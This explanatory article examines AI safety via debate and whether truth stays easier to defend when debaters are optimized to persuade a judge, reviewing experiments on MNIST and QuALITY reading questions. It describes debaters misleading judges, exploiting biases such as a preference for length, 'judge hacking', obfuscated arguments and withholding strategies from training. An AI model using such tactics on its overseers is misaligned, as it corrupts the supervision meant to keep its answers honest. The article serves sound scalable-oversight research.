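# Does Truth Keep Its Advantage in AI Debate When Debaters Are Optimized to Persuade?

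## How debate between AIs is supposed to favour true answers

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and that verdict alone determines each debater's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) so that people could get reliable answers to questions they could not settle on their own.

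The method rests on the assumption that truthful arguments are easier to defend against an opponent than false ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a central premise. If so, a debater wins more often when defending a correct answer than an incorrect one, and the size of that difference is the truth advantage. For debate to work, the truth advantage must remain after training has made both debaters as good at winning verdicts as it can. It isn't obvious that it would, since skilled debaters, like good barristers, may be able to win with a bad case.

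### The supervision problem

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model's training uses those predictions as its reward.

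This works as long as people can recognize a good response. A person can show a robotic gripper how to pick up a block, and the robot can copy the demonstration. People can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can still see whether the robot landed it. Irving and colleagues were worried about tasks where people can neither demonstrate good behaviour nor reliably judge it, because an answer's flaw is too subtle to notice or the behaviour is too complicated to follow. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the proposal, mentions an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

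*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Liu and colleagues list length, persuasiveness and agreement with the annotator's own views among the features that annotators may reward instead. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor.

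One response is to have a second AI look for flaws in the first one's answer. But the criticism may also be wrong in a way the human cannot detect, so the first AI should get a chance to reply, and the critic a chance to answer. A debate continues this exchange to its end. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice shown a single move by a champion program cannot tell whether the move is good. If two copies of the program play the game out from there, the novice only has to count the score at the end.

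### The rules of the game

In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum reward), so each does best by maximizing its own chance of winning.

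The debaters may give the same answer at step 2, and Irving and colleagues stress that nobody in the game has the job of lying, unlike a lawyer with a guilty client. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and simply answer, because the argument exists to produce the training reward.

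The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The two sides improve together and stay equally strong. The proposal depends on this equality because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one couldn't refute.

Later implementations keep the basic structure of debate but change the details. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, trains one player to write solutions to mathematics problems and another to criticize them. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The first player's reward is the share of the eight votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

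Neither version includes a term for truth in the reward, because anyone who already had the true answers could train on them directly and skip the debate. Debaters are instead rewarded for persuading the judge. *AI safety via debate* discusses how dangerous this sounds and considers giving both debaters extra reward when both are honest. But the designers have no independent test of honesty, so the two debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. Irving and colleagues therefore keep the game strictly adversarial, and any truthfulness has to come from each debater facing an opponent who is rewarded for exposing falsehoods. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early formal treatment, calls the distance between the game's answer and the true one "debate error".

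### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The usefulness of the 2018 proposal depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say experiments have to settle whether this is true in each setting. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy.

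Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. The judge can't tell whether there is a better destination, but Bob has a reason to find one, and he proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't considered that, and goes back to favouring Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

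The judge in this story was confident and mistaken at least once. That does no harm, because the debate continues, however sure the judge feels, until an opponent with every incentive to object has no objections left. The debate also narrowed the judge's question from a comparison of every possible destination to how long a passport office takes.

A full answer to the holiday question would cover beaches, prices, weather by month and dozens of other places. Irving and colleagues picture these points and counterpoints as a tree, far too large to show to anyone, and a debate as a single path down it. The path tells us about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong and each picks the most damaging reply available. The rules therefore have to be stricter than in ordinary conversation. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because dropping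 Alaska concedes that Bob's reply was sufficient. A debater who shows that one of the opponent's arguments is false should also win even if the others go unanswered, whereas unanswered arguments cost points in a university debating contest.

That last rule is supposed to give the honest debater an edge, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and the honest debater chooses which part to challenge. A second example, about prime numbers, makes this exact. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below about a million. To avoid checking a million numbers, the judge asks Alice to split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half, and checks only that the two add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. After about twenty rounds,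 the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require, gives a general form of this result. A judge working alone who can perform only fast computations, meaning those whose running time grows as a polynomial of the question's length, can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI supplies a solution to check, the judge can answer those in NP, and each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation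 takes. Under standard conjectures, PSPACE is vastly larger than P or NP. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies the fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that an AI's advantage over people may come less from computation than from facts about the world that people have not learned, which a theory about computation alone would miss.

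In the holiday and prime-counting examples, the argument ends in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Many sound conclusions also rest on a mass of weak evidence, no single piece of which would survive attack as a proof. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters attach a confidence level to each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated, but they admit that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea needs experiments.

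### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues ran the first test on pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only those pixels. One debater was assigned to be honest and the other to lie. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that made a 5 look like a 6.

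The judge had learned to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels before the games, and it did not change during them. The debaters did no learning. They chose each move with a search that simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge to determine how each would end. This made them close to ideal persuaders, because they could check what would fool this particular judge.

In the main version, each debater had to commit in advance to the digit it would argue for, and the judge compared only those two digits. In another version, which was harder for the honest debater, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

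| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, liar not committed | Honest win rate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison between the last column and the random-pixel results is reasonably fair, even though choosing between two digits looks easier than choosing among ten. For each image, the experimenters played out all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any one of them succeeded. With random pixels, too, the judge is right only when the true digit outscores all nine others.

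The liar did much better when it could change its claim as the pixels were revealed than when it had to commit to one lie. Without that commitment, the honest player won only 51.0% of four-pixel games when it had to move first, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels. This fits the holiday example, where switching to Hawaii loses the game. In both, much of the honest player's advantage comes from holding the opponent to one claim.

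OpenAI's explanation was that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. That seems right for digits and this judge, but later experiments had to test whether it also holds for written arguments. Even with digits, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and the judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was an artefact of the rules. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke, so the honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

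The OpenAI team also tried an informal version with people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued in plain English before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal only one pixel per game. The liar had to keep inventing details. For example, if the honest player said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and the honest player would ask why there was no green just above or below it. The honest player usually won, though the team reported no formal results. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard work for a person. It might be easier for a fast machine.

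### Terms from the later experiments

In the digit game, unlike in the original proposal, the experimenters assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Nearly all later experiments do the same. Irving and colleagues justify this by saying that if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would adopt it. Assigning sides also lets researchers measure the truth advantage separately from persuasiveness, which is a debater's win rate averaged over correct and incorrect assignments.

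Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert may be misleading the judge and there is no second expert to say so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

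Experimenters also need debaters with some advantage over the judge, which they commonly create in one of two ways. With an information gap, the debaters can read and quote from material that the judge cannot read, such as a long story. The digit game had an information gap, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged using "knows more" as a substitute for "thinks better". With a reasoning gap, judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at working things out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI will include reasoning and other skills, so experiments with hidden texts alone cannot fully test the proposal. The distinction matters for the truth advantage because an honest debater with a hidden text can quote a passage that the judge can trust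 to be genuine, while one defending a tricky piece of reasoning may have no comparable evidence to show.

Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so many studies use best-of-N sampling instead. The model writes N versions of an argument, and a scoring model picks the one it rates most convincing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used up to sixteen versions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like training, this method favours persuasive arguments, but it can only select among arguments the model could already write.

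### The assumption in four premises

"Truth is easier to defend" combines several claims, and evidence for one may be little evidence for another. The list below is a reconstruction, since Irving and colleagues state only the claim about lies and refutations and treat the rest as hopes and worries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable list of what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It requires human judgments that reliably reward correct answers, a protocol that defeats arguments whose flaws nobody can find, and training that comes close to equilibrium. It also requires a guarantee that the debaters are not holding back winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. These requirements roughly match premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 differs because experimenters can test it fairly directly, by varying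 the debaters' skill and counting verdicts.

1. Skill at persuading helps the true side more than the false side. A better debater makes a better case for whatever it has to defend, lies included. The honest case has to gain more from the extra skill, or the truth advantage will shrink as debaters improve.

2. The judge's errors do not favour the false side. A judge who errs often can still give a useful training signal if the mistakes fall on both sides alike. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. When a falsehood is what the judge believed to begin with, the honest debater starts behind and may never catch up. A weakness for long speeches or technical jargon works differently, since either debater can exploit it. It tilts verdicts towards falsehood only if liars get more out of it, although it can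 also drown out the evidence when both sides use it.

3. The honest debater can find the flaw in a false case and show it to the judge. Finding it takes ability: in the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong. Equal strength may not be enough, because a liar might build an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that neither debater can locate the error even though both know the conclusion is false. Showing the flaw is a further step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about "free functors", in front of a judge who has never heard of them. The judge might still follow the logic of the inference, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about that, and it is hard not to.

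4. Training on verdicts produces true answers, not tricks on the judge. The first three premises could all hold for debaters at equilibrium while real training never gets there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that goes back to lying. Training may also find systematic errors in the judge that nobody knew about, a failure that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking. After their own training runs, Kenton and colleagues concluded that judge hacking is probably the default result unless the designers restrict the players. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer and longer until it was winning on almost every problem, whether or not the solution it attacked was correct.

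## How persuasiveness and the advantage of truth are measured

Testing whether persuasive skill helps the true side more than the false side requires one measure of a debater's skill and another of how much the debater gains by arguing for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues defined both for their 2024 experiments. In those experiments, only the debaters could read the story being debated, and each question about it had two possible answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting.

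### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to argue for than others, so a debater might do well only because it was assigned the easy ones. Khan and colleagues therefore run each match twice, with the debaters swapping answers, and average the two win rates. A debater that wins 80% of its debates with one set of answers and 30% with the other averages 55%, which makes it slightly more persuasive than its opponent, at 45%.

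A win rate also depends on the opponent, since 55% against a strong debater takes more skill than 55% against a weak one. Chess has the same problem, and Khan and colleagues borrow its solution, the Elo rating. Each player gets a single number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If the ratings are E1 and E2, the first player's expected win rate is:

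1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win half their debates, and a player rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten debates for every one it loses. Only the difference between ratings affects the expected result, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, all versions of four language models. Some used best-of-N sampling, and some revised their arguments after criticism. Each met four opponents, never a copy of itself, on 291 questions. A program then searched for the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the actual ones. A debater's rating depends on which model judges the debates. For example, when GPT-4-Turbo judged a match between a version of itself and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won 18% of the debates. Taken alone, that result implies a rating gap of about 260 points.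 When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same match, its own version won 30%, which implies a gap of only about 140 points.

A developer can measure persuasiveness by counting wins and fitting ratings without knowing the right answers, even on questions that no person can answer, which are the ones debate is meant for. Measuring the truth advantage does require the answers, so a developer training on such questions could see persuasiveness rise without being able to tell directly whether the truth advantage was rising too.

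### Separate ratings for the true and the false side

Khan and colleagues measure the truth advantage by giving each debater two further ratings, E^C for when it defends the correct answer and E^I for when it defends the incorrect one. The judge's chance of picking the correct answer depends on the E^C of the debater defending it and the E^I of the opponent.

Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when both debaters are copies of one model. Both ratings then belong to that model, and putting them into the Elo formula gives:

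judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E^C − E^I)/400))

This version follows from Khan and colleagues' definitions, though they do not write it out. The table shows what it implies for different gaps between the two ratings. The last column gives the truth advantage in percentage points. At 76% accuracy, for example, the copy with the correct answer wins 76% of debates and the other copy wins 24%, a difference of 52 points.

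| Gap (E^C − E^I) | Calculation | Judge accuracy | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 1 / (1 + 3.16) | 24% | −52 points |
| 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% | 0 points |
| 200 | 1 / (1 + 0.316) | 76% | 52 points |
| 400 | 1 / (1 + 0.1) | 91% | 82 points |

The overall level of the ratings has no effect on accuracy. A debater could gain 300 points on both sides and the judge would be right exactly as often as before. It is even possible for a debater to be better than another on both sides and still produce worse verdicts. Here are two debaters with invented ratings:

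| Invented debater | E^C | E^I | Gap | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 350 | 50 | 57% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 64% |

A is much more persuasive than B. When they debate each other, A wins 91% of the time when it has the correct answer and 81% of the time when it has the incorrect one. But if a developer replaced two copies of B with two copies of A, judge accuracy would fall from 64% to 57%. Accuracy would be even lower in debates between A and B, averaging 55%, because the judge would be right 91% of the time when A had the correct answer but only 19% of the time when B had it. This is one reason to measure accuracy in self-play, where neither side is stronger overall.

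A wide gap can also be misleading, because models trained with human feedback often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, even if their instructions forbid it. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so it lowers E^I and raises accuracy. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model conceded every time it was on the wrong side, accuracy would be 100%, but the method would be useless on questions where the model didn't know the right answer either. When they gave the debater with the wrong answer its own tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. They settled on identical instructions for both sides and chose between instructions by Elo rating instead of accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses rating points. Training on verdicts would probably remove concessions too, along with any part of the truth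 advantage that came from the models' reluctance to lie.

The gap also reflects what the judge already knew. If a judge picks the correct answer 76% of the time before reading the debate, the debaters may have contributed nothing to a 200-point gap afterwards. Khan and colleagues check for this with a "naive" judge who sees only the question and the two answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead has each judge answer once before the debate and once after it.

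The formula gives only a prediction. It assumes that one number can describe a debater's strength on each side against every opponent. That assumption would be wrong if some styles of argument worked well against one kind of debater and badly against another. The tournament included no self-play, so Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy separately, on 400 different questions.

### Three claims about truth and skill

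Someone who says that truth has the advantage in debate could mean any of these:

1. Truth has an advantage at a given level of skill. For some particular debater, E^C is higher than E^I.
2. The advantage grows with skill. More persuasive debaters have a wider gap between E^C and E^I than less persuasive ones.
3. The advantage survives any amount of optimization. However hard training pushes a debater to win, E^C stays above E^I.

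Testing a single debater on questions with known answers is enough to check whether truth has an advantage. Checking whether that advantage grows as debaters get stronger requires testing debaters of several strengths. If the gap were 150 points for all of them, truth would have an advantage at every level, but the advantage would not be growing.

Truth's advantage can grow over the tested range of optimization and still disappear beyond it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a debater's gap is 100 points before optimization, 200 after a little and 250 after more. Judge accuracy rises from 64% to 76% and then 81%, and an experimenter who stopped there would report steady improvement. With further training, however, the debater discovers a trick that persuades this judge whatever the answer. Both copies now use it, so the gap falls to zero and judge accuracy falls to 50%.

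Debate doesn't need the advantage to keep growing. If the gap shrank from 300 points to 100 and stayed there, correct answers would still earn more reward than incorrect ones. The third claim is worded to cover "any amount" of optimization because a developer may not know in advance how much optimization debaters will undergo in training.

Khan and colleagues found support for the first two claims on their reading questions, and they describe their results as "weak evidence" about optimal play. Extrapolating from these results requires care, partly because the choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than the optimization did. Comparing debaters by rating is therefore partly a comparison of weak models with strong ones. A stronger model may be better at both finding the right passage in a story and persuading a judge, but optimizing one model further against the same judge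 might not improve both skills.

### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

The ratings above come from debates with assigned sides. A model trained by debate would give its own answers, so the relevant measure is proposer accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Kenton and colleagues measure this in their mathematics experiments by checking each solution's final answer against a reference answer. This check does not affect the reward.

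Judge accuracy can be higher or lower than proposer accuracy. If a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, and the judge approves those and rejects the rest, judge accuracy is 100% but proposer accuracy is only 50%. The two can also be equal when the judge catches no mistakes. If a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge approves all 100, both accuracies are 95%.

Researchers who study verdicts on proposed answers prefer scores that a judge can't raise by approving everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

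Whether a debater chooses its side changes what it learns. With assigned sides, the model has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and is then rewarded for misleading the judge. With chosen sides, a truth advantage means the model is rewarded more often for picking the correct answer. Suppose the advantage is 200 Elo points and the opponent takes whichever answer is left. A model that can identify the correct answer wins 76% of the time by choosing it and 24% of the time by choosing the other. With an advantage of only 50 points, the figures are 57% and 43%, so the reward is noisier but still favours the correct answer.

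Kenton and colleagues let the solver propose its own answer, and they contrast this with earlier training runs in which debaters had to argue for the incorrect answer half the time. If debate is meant to train a truthful model, the sides debaters choose and the proposer's accuracy are closer to what matters. Assigned sides are still useful for testing, because a model that always chose the truth would provide no evidence about how well a lie would have done. It might also have chosen the truth because it had not yet been trained hard enough to find lies that work.

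Judge accuracy still matters for training because the verdicts supply the reward, but an average doesn't show how the errors are spread across questions. With an accuracy of 76%, the correct side might win about three debates in four on every question, and training would then favour the correct answer throughout. Or the correct side might always win on 76% of the questions and always lose on the other 24%, where training would teach the model the wrong answer. A single pair of ratings would be consistent with either case. Khan and colleagues explicitly assume, when they define persuasiveness, that debaters perform equally well across all questions.

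### The meaning of "persuasive"

A debater can score as persuasive on this measure without being deceptive, because the measure averages its results with correct and incorrect answers. If debater B from the earlier example improved only at defending correct answers, so that its E^C rose from 100 to 300 while its E^I stayed at 0, B would become more persuasive and judge accuracy would rise from 64% to 85%. But a debater could also raise its score through trickery, such as exploiting a judge's preference for long speeches.

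When the paper appeared online, one reader was surprised that the experimenters had used best-of-N sampling to make the debaters more persuasive. He had expected them to train the debaters directly against the judge, by calculating which small changes to the model would raise the judge's approval and making them. He thought results from best-of-N sampling would generalize much less.

Khan, the paper's first author, disagreed, arguing that best-of-N sampling is a very good approximation of what reinforcement learning would do. He worried that "persuasiveness" might be the wrong word, but thought it reasonable for comparing two debaters, since a debater that wins whichever answer it has to defend is the more persuasive one. According to another, more cautious reply, the approximation holds only for "moderate amounts" of training, and real training would probably apply much more pressure. The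 reader then explained that he had expected a different procedure and wasn't calling the word wrong.

The definition seems to me a sound description of who wins. The reader's doubt is about the third claim, because a few samples per argument put far less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

Another commenter objected to the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They wanted "Led" instead of "Leads" because people who read only the title might conclude that making AI systems more persuasive is good in general. The past tense would have limited the claim to the experiments. Others in the discussion thought titles have no room for such caveats.

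Khan has also urged researchers to treat persuasiveness as relative to the judge and the form of the exchange. In a debate between two answers, the judge can believe only one side, but in consultancy the judge may find the consultant convincing whichever answer it defends. If a consultant always persuades the judge but is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is 50%. With two equally persuasive debaters, the judge can still have a good chance of being right.

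The choice of judge matters just as much. Khan and colleagues tested two of their weaker debaters, which AI judges had rated 139 points apart, with human judges and got very similar results for both. Evidently people and language models differ in what persuades them, so a truth advantage measured with one kind of judge may not hold with the other.

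## Experiments in which only the debaters can read the text

The best evidence that persuasive skill helps the true side more than the false side comes from reading tests in which the judge sees only the passages of a story that the debaters quote. Nearly all these experiments draw their questions from one set, which makes results easier to compare across years and models.

### The reading task and the quote tool

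QuALITY, released in 2022, is a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The question writers had read each text in full. Other people then tried to answer the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to skim the text. Debate researchers prefer the questions that every unhurried reader got right and most skimmers got wrong, because these have a clear answer that is hard to find by skimming.

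Most of the debates are about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Each question comes with four answers. The experimenters keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, in most studies the one that careful readers considered most tempting. The events are fictional, so general knowledge helps the judge little. Michael and colleagues asked their judges before each debate how likely each answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates the probability was between 45% and 55%.

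*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reproduces a debate about why a family is travelling together. The first debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and offers as proof a line from a character called Reba, "We can have all the babies we want." The opponent argues that they hope to make money, and quotes Grampa boasting about a hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading a quotation.

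A judge who can't see the story needs a way to tell real quotations from invented ones. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters marked their quotations and a program searched the story for each one, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. The tool doesn't check whether a quotation is relevant or whether the next sentence in the story reverses its meaning, so the opponent has to point out those problems.

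### Early results with people and with Claude 2

Parrish and colleagues published two papers in 2022 with the results in their titles: *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. The debaters and judges were all people. The judges could look at the story for a short time, so the information gap between them and the debaters was narrower than in later experiments.

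In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges altogether and let them question the debaters and decide when to stop. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The judge's final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1.

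Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Debates also ended sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in the consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start and ending the session there.

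When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no detectable difference. Michael and colleagues saw a hopeful pattern, because accuracy with the more skilled human debaters was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy, but neither difference was significant. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. As a consultant, it left judges right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases.

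The researchers also read the human debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. More skilled honest debaters would make that mistake less often, which is a reason to expect judges' accuracy to rise. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed strategies that would have worked.

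Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* tested more directly whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, trained by reinforcement learning to raise the judge's confidence in their answer. Each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Training raised their Elo ratings and best-of-N sampling raised them further, but judge accuracy showed no strong tendency to rise with the ratings. Radhakrishnan suspected that models at Claude 2's level were too weak for the effect to appear.

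In that experiment, the judge's accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training did rise, from 73.1% to 77.7%, over 50 training steps in which it learned to predict the correct answers. A model that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, even with the same training. The judge had evidently become better at evaluating arguments, but this doesn't show that truth had become easier to defend.

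### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues reported the trend that Radhakrishnan had looked for but not found. In each of their debates' three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time after reading all earlier rounds, so they could answer each other from the second round on.

Model judges favour longer arguments. In a trial tournament with debaters aiming for 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with the word count. The main experiments therefore capped every transcript at 900 words, with 150 per round for each of two debaters or 300 per round for a single consultant. Model judges also tend to favour answers in a particular position, so they judged every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

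To make debaters more persuasive without training them, the researchers used two methods:

- In best-of-N sampling, with N as high as 32, the scoring model was GPT-4-Turbo. It could not see the story, and it read each argument opposite a stock reply saying only "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
- In critique and refinement, another model read the story and wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft argument. GPT-4-Turbo chose the most helpful, and the debater revised its draft accordingly.

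In one example of best-of-N sampling, the debater had to show that a story's narrator, Corrigan, does not admire a stranger called Gorb. The scoring model assigned a probability of about 99.98% that the debater was right when given one version of its argument and 95.4% when given another, so the procedure kept the first. Best-of-N worked better than critique and refinement, though GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 versions. The 32-version setting made the model write more randomly, and the researchers suspected that the writing had become too random.

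The tournament included seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. After each of its four rounds, the organizers paired debaters with similar records. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and the gap between their ratings for correct and incorrect answers was wider for models with higher overall ratings. When each model debated a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated models. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

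For the main comparison with human judges, the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21. To avoid using the correct answers in the selection, they chose people who agreed with one another and gave clear explanations. These 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
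| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% |

The 89% comes from the people who tested QuALITY. Khan and colleagues chose their questions more strictly and expected readers to do at least that well on them. The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Debate clearly helped both kinds of judge. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished transcript.

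Optimizing consultants had the opposite effect. As the number of sampled arguments rose, judge accuracy fell, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so those arguing for wrong answers have more room to improve and more deceptive approaches left to discover.

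The upward trend among debaters comes partly from comparing GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, and Arnesen and colleagues consider it ambiguous for debaters at GPT-4's level. The pilot experiments with human judges support this caution. The GPT-4 debaters in these pilots ranged from no optimization to best-of-16, and judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates, including 88% with the most heavily optimized version. Each pilot used different questions, which could have hidden a small improvement, but human accuracy dropped clearly only when the researchers substituted Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

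The experiments showed no sign of judge hacking. Accuracy was higher when GPT-4-Turbo both scored the arguments and judged the debate than when GPT-4-Base did the scoring. If best-of-N sampling had been selecting tricks that worked on GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy should have fallen most when GPT-4-Turbo did both. But a rare trick might not appear among 32 arguments.

### Debaters trained on the judge's verdicts

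Arnesen and colleagues put more pressure on the debater to persuade by training the model itself. They first taught Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B to imitate transcripts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They then trained it with a version of direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two responses more likely. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate to its end from each speech and used the judge's final confidence to set how strongly the model should prefer one over the other. They used 1,252 questions for this stage and didn't tell the model or the judge which answers were correct.

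The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on verdicts from the earlier human experiments. This training made it more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

The final debater won 82.5% of its debates against the one that had only imitated transcripts. In self-play on 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debater (p < 10⁻⁶). This was the first time training debaters to win had clearly made a judge more accurate on this task.

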